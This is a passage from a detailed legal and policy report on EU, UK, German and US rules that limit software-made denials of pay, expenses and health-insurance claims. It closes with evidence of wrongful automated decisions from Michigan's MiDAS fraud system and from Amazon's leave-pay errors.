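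On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further in the drivers' favour. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary reports that the court found Ola had wrongly rejected the drivers' renewed requests for information about its fraud probability score, earning profiles and ride allocation. Ola had to provide enough information for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. The court also held that human intervention must be meaningful and "not just a token act". It objected to the PDF format because the drivers were entitled to a machine-readable copy of their data.

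The same court largely ruled against Uber in the deactivation case that day. Uber had not shown that its risk team's part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. After that ruling, an employer cannot safely assume that a person's approval takes a denial outside Article 22. It would do better to record what the reviewer read and why the reviewer agreed. The courts had little evidence on whether reviewers catch mistakes.

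### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Ola made and carried out its own decisions, but many payers get a score or recommendation from another company's software. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave her only a general explanation and argued that it merely supplied information while the lender made the decision.

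The court disagreed and ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to enter, refuse or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency could refuse to give one on the grounds that it had not decided anything, and the lender would not know how the agency had reached the score.

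Two years before SCHUFA, Gellert and colleagues wrote that Article 22 arguably did not apply when a bank employee denied a loan on an AI system's recommendation. That position is harder to defend after SCHUFA. If the engineer's manager routinely follows the label "Rejection recommended", a court could treat the recommendation as the decision, even though the manager can overrule it.

The comparison is limited because SCHUFA was a separate company with its own method, while an expense agent applies a policy that the employer wrote. The employer can read that policy and would usually have to answer for the result itself. The court also left open how strongly someone must rely on a score, so it is unclear whether the ruling would cover a manager who overrules the agent in one case out of ten.

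The UK kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 from February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it, and give them a way to contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a nominal human review still does not exempt a decision from these safeguards.

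An employer in London could therefore let its agent deny the claim for the late checkout, provided the engineer can get a person to review the denial afterwards. Tighter limits still apply to health data and other sensitive information, so the employer could not simply extend the same arrangement to sick pay. Most expense products do not seem to have a formal step for requesting human intervention, and it is unclear whether telling employees to email the finance department is enough.

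### Refusing to pay platform workers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, will give stronger rights to people who get work through apps. It applies to companies that use automated systems to organise work for customers, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. Its rules on data and automated decisions cover self-employed workers as well as employees. The engineer's employer is not a platform in this sense, but the directive is worth reading closely because it deals specifically with refusing to pay people.

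Article 10(5) requires "a human being" to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or "any other decision of equivalent detriment". It does not mention refusing payment, but Article 11 requires the platform to give the worker written reasons if an automated system takes or supports a decision to refuse payment for work. The worker must receive these reasons no later than the day the refusal takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply.

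Under the directive, software can generally refuse payment as long as the platform explains the refusal and reviews it on request. A driver could argue that losing a month's earnings is as bad as a suspension and therefore needs a human decision under Article 10(5). That argument may well succeed for a large sum. But it is hard to read Article 10(5) as covering every refusal to pay, because it leaves such refusals out, while Articles 9 and 11 list them next to suspension and termination. The directive's recitals follow the same pattern. The GDPR also applies, so a platform that lets software refuse payment without a human decision may still need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

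Articles 10 and 11 of the directive also cover decisions that a system only "supported". A platform can avoid Article 22's rules by having a person make a real decision, but if that person used the software's recommendation to refuse a claim, the directive still requires a written explanation.

Some of the drafting is odd. Article 11 is headed "Human review", but the text requires only "the digital labour platform" to review the decision. The clearest role for a person is to discuss the reasons with the worker, as a contact with the competence, training and authority to do so. If a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision. But a driver who complains ten days after a refusal could receive a timely reply on day 24, after the deadline for correcting the decision has passed.

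A worker whose claim goes unanswered may have no right to an explanation. According to the recitals, workers should be able to get one for "the lack of a decision", but Article 11 itself refers only to decisions.

Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers the grounds on which their systems refuse payment and the main parameters the systems use. Platforms must provide this information by a worker's first working day, before changes that affect working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. If a hidden note like those some expense agents accept determined whether a courier got paid, it would be hard to reconcile with this duty. Platforms must also give the people who oversee their systems the authority to override decisions, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. A finance employee who overrules an expense agent has no such specific protection.

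EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. As of late November, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would miss the deadline. Human Rights Watch wants the European Commission to start proceedings, which can end in fines, against late governments. Employers' groups have instead asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive.

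A directive generally gives workers no rights against a private company until their country adopts it. A courier in Berlin whose app refuses to pay can still use Article 22 of the GDPR, but cannot yet insist on an answer within two weeks.

### Does the EU AI Act cover expense claims?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. In employment, these include systems intended for decisions "affecting terms of work-related relationships", for promotion and dismissal, and for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. An agent that sets pay or decides who gets a bonus probably counts as high-risk.

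Expense claims are harder to classify. The engineer could argue that reimbursement is a term of her employment. Her employer could answer that the agent applies the existing terms without changing them, and that the category covers larger matters. The employer's argument seems slightly stronger if the agent only compares a receipt with a travel policy. The Act also exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as extracting the date and amount from a receipt. But this exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so software that scores each employee's likelihood of fraud from her past claims is much more likely to be high-risk.

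Even then, the Act would not require a person to make every denial. The employer would have to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and inform workers and their representatives before using it. An employee could also ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affected her. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for the employment category.

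### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California has passed its own law on automated decisions at work, after one failed attempt. In September 2025, the legislature approved SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act" (full text in LegiScan's *CA SB7*, 2025). The bill covered independent contractors as well as employees, and it defined an "employment-related decision" to include anything that materially affects a worker's wages, benefits or compensation. It required employers to give workers written notice at least 30 days before first using a system for such decisions, and to keep a list of all the systems in use.

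However, SB 7 would have required employers to use a human reviewer only for discipline, termination and deactivation, not for pay claims. An employee whose bonus depended on software would have known about the software but could not have demanded that a person make the decision.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act on October 13, 2025. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) reports that he shared the concerns behind the bill but thought its restrictions "overly broad", and that he considered some employers' uses of AI "partially covered" by forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency. According to the National Law Review, he also objected that the bill did not directly address incidents of misuse.

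Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote that bill, then introduced a narrower one, SB 947. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

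The employer must also explain to the employee, in a separate written notice, that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. The notice must include a way to reach someone who can tell her more. She can ask for a description of her data that the system used.

This review is stronger than a simple approval, because the reviewer needs a reason to believe the software. The law does not define "primarily", so an employer might claim that the software was only one factor among several, and the National Law Review expects litigation over the word. However, once someone shows that an automated system played a part in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the rules.

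SB 947's duty to corroborate does not cover denials of pay or expenses. However, SB 947 also prohibits employers from using an automated decision system to violate any labour law, and this rule could apply to such denials. Section 2802 is a labour law, so if an agent denies an expense that the employee had to incur, the employer may break both laws.

That argument is uncertain. The definition of an automated decision system covers scores, classifications and recommendations, which fits an expense agent well, but the system must also "materially" affect people, and a court might doubt that $40 is material. The definition also excludes calculators and databases, and it requires a kind of data analysis that a fixed rule, such as rejecting hotel rates above $150 a night, may not involve.

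Enforcement would mostly depend on public officials. The Labor Commissioner could investigate and fine an employer $500 per violation, and public prosecutors could sue. SB 947 gives employees no separate right to sue, although the National Law Review expects some to try under another California law that lets workers enforce the Labor Code on the state's behalf. A collective agreement could waive SB 947 if it does so explicitly and itself protects workers from algorithmic management.

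The privacy agency's rules that Newsom mentioned still apply to the businesses they cover. They cover more decisions about pay than SB 947 does, because they classify compensation decisions as significant and require notice when software replaces or largely replaces human judgment in making them. An expense reimbursement may not count as compensation, though, since it only returns money the employee has already spent for the employer.

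SB 947 will fairly often apply to an employer that follows Hopkins & Carley's advice to handle policy breaches through discipline. Suppose the agent flags the engineer's hotel receipt as fake, and her employer gives her a written warning mainly because of the flag. From July 2027, a person will have to corroborate the flag first, perhaps by calling the hotel. If the employer only denies her $180 claim, the law does not require anyone to corroborate the flag.

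## How do insurance laws keep the final denial with a person?

About a dozen US states have adopted a health insurance rule close to approve-only automation. Insurers may use software to help review a treatment, and some states expressly let software approve one, but it may not be the sole basis for denying a treatment as medically unnecessary. A treatment is medically necessary if the patient's condition calls for it under accepted clinical criteria. The statutes call the insurer's check for medical necessity "utilization review", which includes prior authorization and reviews during and after treatment.

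Suppose the engineer hurts her back and her doctor asks her insurer to approve an MRI. The insurer's AI agent concludes that she should try six weeks of physiotherapy first. The state laws differ on what must happen before the insurer can deny the request on that basis.

### California and the states that followed

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1120 on September 28, 2024, and it took effect the following January, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions. The reviewer must consider the recommendation of the patient's doctor and the patient's history and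 individual circumstances.

The software must also use the patient's own records, not only data about a group. So an agent could not conclude that the engineer should wait just because most people with back pain recover without a scan.

The law is less clear about approvals. One provision lets ordinary plan staff approve a request, but another reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, and approving a scan could count as such a determination. Because the second provision refers back to the rule on denials, software can probably approve the scan. Washington's legislators avoided this ambiguity by stating that algorithms may "process and approve" requests.

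California also makes a denial easier to trace. The insurer's written notice to the doctor must name the professional responsible and give a direct phone number.

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own laws in 2025. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Indiana also passed a law in 2026. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) calls it unique because it deals with how insurers reduce bills.

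| Law | In force | Central rule |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | Software may not deny on medical necessity; a licensed professional decides |
| Texas SB 815 | September 1, 2025, for plans issued or renewed from January 1, 2026 | Software may not make a denial "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 1, 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 1, 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis; a physician or clinical peer decides |
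| Washington SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | AI may not be the sole means; a licensed professional decides |
| Arizona HB 2175 | After June 30, 2026 | A medical director uses independent judgment |
| Iowa HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis; a qualified reviewer decides |
| Indiana HB 1271 | July 1, 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for reducing a bill on medical necessity |
| Colorado HB26-1139 | January 1, 2027 | A qualified person reviews any denial that AI recommends |
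| Georgia SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | A person reviews the case before software issues a denial |
| Utah SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | The reviewer uses independent judgment |

### AI may not be the "sole basis"

The most common wording, which is also the weakest, prohibits denials based only on AI. Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) bars an AI-based algorithm from being the "sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care on medical necessity. Iowa's law has a similar limit and expressly lets an algorithm do the first review, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Colorado's law is similar. Its co-sponsor Sheila Lieder said in EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare* that AI can speed up approvals but "cannot be used exclusively to deny coverage".

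If a state had only this rule, an agent could analyse the engineer's request, recommend denying the scan and write the letter. The insurer would need only one other ground for its decision, and a clerk's note that the engineer had not yet tried physiotherapy might be enough. Similarly, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a person to sign off on the AI's proposal but did not specify what signing off involves.

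Besides the "sole basis" wording, Nebraska, Iowa and Colorado each require a qualified person to make the decision. Indiana's law is narrower. It covers downcoding, a partial denial in which an insurer pays a bill under a cheaper code than the one the doctor used, for example by treating a long consultation as a short one. Insurers can't use software alone to downcode a bill on medical necessity unless a person has first read the patient's medical record. An article on Mondaq describes that person as any human employee or contractor, while Silverboard and colleagues describe a health professional. The difference matters because a clerk can confirm that a record exists but can't judge whether a long consultation was necessary.

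Indiana also restricts the other side, since doctors and hospitals may not use AI to submit a claim that nobody has reviewed.

Most of these laws apply only to decisions about medical necessity, and insurers can deny claims for many other reasons. The engineer's policy might exclude the scan, the clinic might be outside the insurer's network, or her cover might have lapsed. An agent could deny her claim on any of these grounds without breaking California's rule, even if it had misread the policy.

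### A licensed person must decide

A second design gives the decision to someone with a medical licence. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) allows only a licensed physician or health professional to deny prior authorization on medical necessity. Its sponsor, Tina Orwall, argues in Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) that only physicians should be able to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm. Her law, however, also lets other licensed professionals deny requests within their field.

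This design still lets the software recommend a denial. An insurer could have its agent select the relevant pages of the engineer's records, explain why physiotherapy should come first and draft the letter, so that the doctor only has to agree. Requiring a licensed doctor makes it more likely that the reviewer could spot a mistake, but doesn't ensure that she has time to look for one. Washington and California both require the reviewer to consider the patient's history and circumstances, so signing without reading would break the law, but this would be hard for the patient to prove.

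Texas may have the strictest rule, depending on how courts read the phrase "wholly or partly". The final text from the Texas Legislature bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". If a doctor follows an AI agent's recommendation to deny a claim, the claimant could argue that the agent partly made the decision. An earlier draft, Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would also have barred software from suggesting or recommending a denial or assisting in one, but the final version dropped those words. The insurer could therefore argue that legislators considered banning recommendations and decided against it. The insurer seems to have the better argument, though Texas officials can inspect its system at any time and may disagree.

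The Texas law also exempts administrative support and fraud detection. An agent could flag the bill for the engineer's scan as suspicious and hold the payment while someone investigates. The insurer could say it had not yet decided anything about medical necessity, so the ban did not apply.

The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) flatly bans software from denying, delaying or modifying care, and the ban itself doesn't mention medical necessity. The bill applies to tools that insurers use for utilization review, so it may not cover a system that only checks whether someone has paid her premiums. It also doesn't ban software from making recommendations.

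Georgia lets software handle more of the process. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* allows AI to "participate in decision-making processes" but not to issue a denial until a person has conducted a review in which a clinical peer participates. The agent could then send the denial itself. The law does not clearly require the clinical peer to make the decision, though the software may never "supersede the judgment" of that peer. If the peer thought the engineer needed the scan, the agent could not overrule that judgment, but another human reviewer might try to.

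### The reviewer must use independent judgment

Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) originally contained a ban that named AI, but the final law doesn't mention AI. It requires an insurer's medical director to individually review every denial based on medical necessity, whether the patient is seeking approval before treatment (prior authorization) or the provider is claiming payment afterwards. The director must use "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". Utah adopted nearly the same wording for prior authorization.

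Requiring a person to review each denial individually avoids arguments about what counts as AI, because the requirement is the same whether a language model, a fixed rule or a nurse recommended denying the scan. It should also rule out signing a batch of denials at once, which critics accuse the insurer Cigna of doing.

A medical director could still read the agent's recommendation, skim the records and agree. If he agrees 98 times out of 100, the agent may be very accurate or he may have stopped checking. Arizona's law doesn't require him to record his reasons. Two Pennsylvania bills would require reviewers to document their assessment, but the House version had stalled by May 2026, according to the National Law Review. A pending Oklahoma bill would be weaker than Arizona's law. It would require a qualified person to review each decision but wouldn't prevent that person from relying on the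 AI's output, according to Mondaq.

Reporting can help regulators see patterns that a single patient couldn't. Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of their prior authorization denials in which AI assisted. Maryland collects quarterly information on AI's role in denials. Silverboard and colleagues report that a 2026 law, HB 1563, also lets Maryland's insurance commissioner investigate significant increases in denials. These figures can't show whether a particular denial was wrong, but a sudden rise after an insurer installs a new agent would be a good reason to examine a sample of denials.

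### Delays and incentives

Several states also regulate delay, because an agent that can't deny a scan might still hold it up by asking for one more document. California bars software from delaying care on grounds of medical necessity and lets insurers request only the information they reasonably need. In Nebraska, which is stricter about missed deadlines, an insurer must decide an urgent request within 72 hours and any other within seven days, or the treatment counts as authorized.

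Nebraska's deadlines begin only when the insurer has "all necessary information", so a request for more records could still postpone them. But automatic approval gives the insurer a good reason to answer complete requests on time. An employer could similarly treat an expense claim with a readable receipt as approved if nobody answers within, say, 30 days.

The Nebraska law also bars insurers from rewarding or penalising medical reviewers according to how many denials they issue or uphold. A physician who hears an appeal must not have been directly involved in the first denial or have a financial interest in the result. Doctors must also get 60 days' notice of a new prior authorization requirement.

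### Employees outside state law

Many employees get none of these state protections because of how their employer pays for health cover. Some employers buy a policy, and the insurer pays the claims. Others have self-funded (or self-insured) plans, which means they pay the claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. ERISA, a 1974 federal statute on employee benefits, generally stops states from applying their insurance laws to self-funded plans. KFF Health News notes that many employers use such plans and that only the federal government can regulate them.

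The engineer may not know which kind of plan she has, because her card can show the same insurer's name either way. If her employer in Sacramento buys a policy, SB 1120 requires a licensed professional to make any decision to deny the scan. If the employer funds the plan itself, SB 1120 generally does not apply, even if the same company uses the same agent to review her request. An insurer might use the same process for both kinds of plan, but the state cannot require this.

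Some states write this limit into their laws. Illinois, for example, excludes self-funded plans from its new law on downcoding, according to Becker's. But ERISA does not cover government employers' plans, and Washington's law includes the state's public employee health programs. A clerk at a state agency there therefore has protection that an employee of a large private company may lack.

Self-funded plans must instead follow the federal regulation on employer benefit plans. For non-urgent medical claims, a plan has 15 days to decide a request made before treatment and 30 days to decide a bill submitted afterwards, and it can extend either deadline by 15 days. If the plan denies the claim, the patient has at least 180 days to appeal.

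The person who decides the appeal can't be the one who made the first denial or that person's subordinate. The new reviewer may not defer to the first decision and must consider everything the patient submits, including new evidence. If the denial rested on a medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a health professional who has suitable training and wasn't consulted the first time. For example, the engineer could submit a specialist's letter about numbness in her leg, and the new reviewer would have to consider it.

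If she loses again, most plans must let her take a dispute over medical judgment to an independent reviewer outside the plan. She can also sue in federal court. A court can order the plan to cover the scan, but it generally can't award her damages for harm caused by going without it.

The federal regulation does not expressly require a person to make the first denial. Its rule on appeals refers to the "individual" who made that decision, probably because the Department of Labor wrote most of the regulation in 2000 and assumed that a person would make it. An employer could therefore argue that its AI agent may deny the scan as long as a person hears the appeal.

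The requirement for a different decision-maker would then achieve little, since any employee is different from the software. The reviewer could also ask the same agent to summarise the case again. The ban on deferring to the first decision is more useful here, because a reviewer who adopts the second summary without opening the records is arguably deferring to the agent's first decision.

### Workers' compensation and Florida's failed bill

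An injured worker's claim can fall outside both state health insurance laws and ERISA. The state laws often don't cover workers' compensation, and Illinois explicitly excludes it from its downcoding law. ERISA exempts plans that an employer maintains only to comply with workers' compensation laws. States have the power to close this gap by writing their own rules for these claims.

Florida tried to close that gap with HB 527, which would have covered workers' compensation along with other insurance. The House passed the bill, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee in March 2026, according to Mondaq. Governor Ron DeSantis had also proposed restricting AI in insurance claims and letting a state body inspect insurers' algorithms.

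According to Mondaq, HB 527 would have allowed AI only as an assistive tool and barred insurers from basing a decision to pay or deny a claim solely on it. This is stricter than letting AI approve claims but not deny them. Suppose a warehouse worker injures his shoulder and submits a $200 claim for physiotherapy that his doctor prescribed. As Mondaq describes HB 527, the insurer could not have let an AI agent approve even that claim on its own. Human review might catch an occasional fraud, but most injured workers would gain nothing from waiting for someone to approve a valid claim.

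### Germany's different rules for granting and refusing

German law distinguishes between granting and refusing an insurance claim more explicitly than most of the US statutes do. Article 22 of the GDPR lets national laws permit solely automated decisions, and section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act does this for claims under insurance contracts. Software may decide a claim on its own if the decision grants the claimant's request, presumably because someone who gets everything she asked for does not need protection from the decision.

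Section 37 gives no such general permission for refusals, but it does let software decide alone when applying binding rules on fees for medical treatment, even if the insurer then pays less than the patient claimed. Germany has an official fee schedule for private medical treatment. If a doctor charges €180 and the schedule allows €140, a private health insurer's software could withhold €40 without involving anyone.

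The insurer must then offer the usual Article 22 safeguards, such as human intervention, and tell the patient about them no later than when it tells her that it won't pay in full. This is a reasonable exception for arithmetic, but the treatment still has to be matched to an item on the schedule, and software can get that wrong.

Section 37 does not allow the insurer to let software alone refuse a scan as medically unnecessary. The insurer would have to rely on another exception in Article 22, such as explicit consent. Section 37 applies only to insurance contracts, so employers can't use it for expense claims. A German employer that wanted software to approve hotel bills on its own, but not deny them, would have to justify this under the GDPR's general rules, though an employee whose claim was paid in full would have little reason to object.

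### The insurers' position

Insurance executives often respond that they don't use AI to deny claims. At a congressional hearing in early 2026, Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, said AI is "never used for a denial". KFF Health News reports that the other executives either denied using the most advanced technology to reject claims or avoided the subject.

A survey by state insurance regulators suggests that most insurers are more interested in automating approvals than denials. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that 68% of companies selling individual major medical cover were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, while 12% were using or exploring it to deny them. The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with a claim that the industry never uses AI for denials, though companies that are only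 exploring the idea may not have denied anyone's claim this way yet.

These statements also depend on what counts as AI. A Cigna spokesperson said that the company's process for denying claims "is not powered by AI", which could be true of a process that uses older software. For example, an insurer could program a fixed rule to deny any scan requested within six weeks of a back injury, and most people wouldn't call that AI. California's ban would probably cover such a rule, because it also applies to an "algorithm, or other software tool". Nebraska's "sole basis" provision might not cover it, because it applies only to AI-based algorithms, although a physician or clinical peer would still have to make the denial.

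Insurers also argue that existing law is enough. Chris Micheli, a lobbyist in Sacramento, told KFF Health News that they believe they are already subject to a welter of regulations. An insurer that wrongly denies a scan has broken its contract and is liable, whether a doctor or an agent made the decision. The lawsuit against UnitedHealthcare over its alleged use of an AI model gives this argument some support, because a federal court let the contract claims proceed in February 2025. But the patients had sued in 2023, and after more than a year they had won only the right to continue, which is too slow for someone who needs treatment this month.

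Insurers have responded differently to the new laws. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska's *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act signed into law* presents the act as the result of a partnership with the state's hospital and medical associations. In Rhode Island, the trade group AHIP criticised a bill to restrict AI in coverage denials in a letter, and the bill failed to pass both chambers. AHIP's spokesperson told KFF Health News that health plans need a consistent national approach. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, said that time spent on a patchwork of state and federal laws leaves less time for getting patients the right care.

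### Can the federal government override the states?

President Trump took up the complaint about a patchwork of state laws in December 2025, when he signed an executive order against "excessive" state regulation of AI. The order calls for challenges to state laws that conflict with federal policy, and the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 to bring them, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026). The order also proposes restricting some federal funding for states that keep such laws.

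An executive order does not itself repeal a state statute. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that the power to override state law generally comes from Congress, which had twice declined to bar states from regulating AI. She thought a legal challenge to the order would very likely succeed. ERISA is a separate question because it is an act of Congress that overrides state law.

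States have continued to legislate, often with support from both parties. Texas's law passed the state Senate 30 to 0, and Washington's passed both chambers unanimously. Arizona's law would be awkward for the task force to challenge, because the federal government would have to argue that a law requiring a medical director to review denials is an AI law.

Congress could set a national rule that also covered self-funded employer plans. The federal government already has a similar rule for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare coverage. Since January 2024, these plans have been able to use AI in coverage decisions, but a physician or another suitable health professional must review decisions on medical necessity. In April 2025, the agency that runs Medicare left further proposed AI safeguards out of its final rule and said it would keep considering the subject.

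Alex Bores, a New York legislator who worked on that state's AI law, doubted that a federal rule was a realistic alternative. He told KFF Health News that the choice for now was between state regulation and no regulation.

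## How often are automated denials wrong?

State legislators restricted automated denials of health care because they feared that insurers' software would deny valid claims. It is hard to find out how often this happens, because payers rarely publish error rates and most claimants never appeal. Some of the most complete figures come from Michigan, where a state agency reviewed more than 60,000 fraud findings against people who had claimed unemployment benefits.

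### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to detect and punish benefit fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a contractor recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture", because staff were reluctant to find claimants guilty of fraud, which they thought was too punitive. MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not use a language model.

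Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment that the claimant caused by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. MiDAS could compare records but had no way to determine what a claimant intended.

MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not break the total down by week, the software spread it evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a welder earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost his job and received benefits for the other nine. MiDAS would record his wages as $400 a week for the whole quarter, so he would appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

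MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether he had intentionally given false information, and it listed possible answers to why he believed he was entitled to benefits. If he chose "I needed the money", MiDAS found him guilty of fraud, even if he had denied giving false information on purpose. The same happened if he answered that someone else had filed the claim for him.

Failing to reply in time also counted as fraud. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. MiDAS reviewed six years of past claims, so it sent many questionnaires to people who no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. The emails telling them to log in did not mention fraud. The agency also kept posting letters to addresses where earlier letters had been undeliverable.

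A claimant found guilty had to repay the benefits with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest of 1% a month. If she did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, and the state could then take the money from her tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. She said she had not known about the questionnaire, although someone opened her online account 22 times between the day MiDAS posted it there and the day of the finding.

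People took part in some of these cases. An examiner opened Cahoo's case, for instance, and staff could make the fraud finding themselves, but they used the same decision trees as the software. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged failing to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions. The fund that received the penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public (2016).

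### What Michigan's review found

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, four months after a group of claimants sued. It then reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
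|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

These figures are unusually good evidence because they don't depend on who chose to appeal. But they don't mean that 85% of the people in the first group were entitled to the money. In most of the reversals, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, so the state's mistake was to punish her. That mistake was still serious, because the punishment could turn a debt of $1,000 into one of $5,000.

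Some reversals also show only that the agency lacked evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains the reversals the agency had made by May 2017 in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. It reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. A few of these claimants may have worked while claiming. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply. So the 85% is best read as the share of computer-only findings that the agency could not support, and whether it can support a finding is a fair test when a government accuses someone of fraud.

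The cases that reached investigators may have been different from the others, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much an investigator helped. The number of cases the computer decided alone is also uncertain. The review put it at 64% of the findings, but according to the district court, the agency had estimated that only about 14.8% potentially resulted from "auto-adjudication", a term the parties used inconsistently. A payer that wants to compare software with people needs a reliable record of who or what decided each claim, and Michigan apparently did not have one.

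Michigan took much longer to repay people than it had taken to find that they committed fraud. The review led to $20.8 million in refunds (Michigan Public, *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases*, 2017). In a separate class action, a judge approved a $20 million settlement on January 29, 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people shared the settlement (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

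In Cahoo's own lawsuit, the district court refused to let her and four others represent everyone MiDAS had accused, because the claimants' experiences differed too much. An appeals court then ruled in favour of two agency supervisors in 2023. In the opinion, available on FindLaw as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the judges stressed that the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. The judges held only that no earlier case had clearly established that the notices were constitutionally inadequate, and did not decide whether they were.

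### Amazon's missing leave pay

Tara Jones, an Amazon warehouse worker in Oklahoma who had recently given birth, noticed that her leave pay was $90 short of the $540 she was owed, and in 2020 she emailed Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive. According to The Independent, the company's internal investigation found that it had been underpaying people on parental, medical and disability leave, and the problem lasted at least 18 months. The Daily Beast's *Buggy Amazon HR System Shortchanged, Even Fired Workers on Leave* summarises an October 2021 New York Times investigation, which found that the errors may have affected as many as 180 warehouses and that Amazon fired some workers after faulty programs recorded them as no-shows.

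Software and administration both contributed to this. The Week's *Amazon concedes its paid and unpaid leave system is 'deficient'* reports that Amazon had outgrown the contractors who ran its leave programme and brought the work in-house, and that its own administrators warned of "inadequate service levels" and "deficient processes". Hinchliffe (2021), in *Amazon has a paid leave problem that costs workers money*, blames both technical mishaps and bureaucracy. Neither article separates the missing pay caused by software from that caused by administration, so the case is not proof that automated decisions fail.

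The Amazon case is more useful as an example of an error that no denial rate would include. As far as the reports show, nobody at Amazon decided that Jones was not entitled to the $90. Her payment was too small, so there was no notice for her to appeal. Axios' *Amazon shortchanged workers on leave* (2021) notes that the problem appears to have received attention only after a worker wrote to Bezos.

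### The lawsuit over nH Predict

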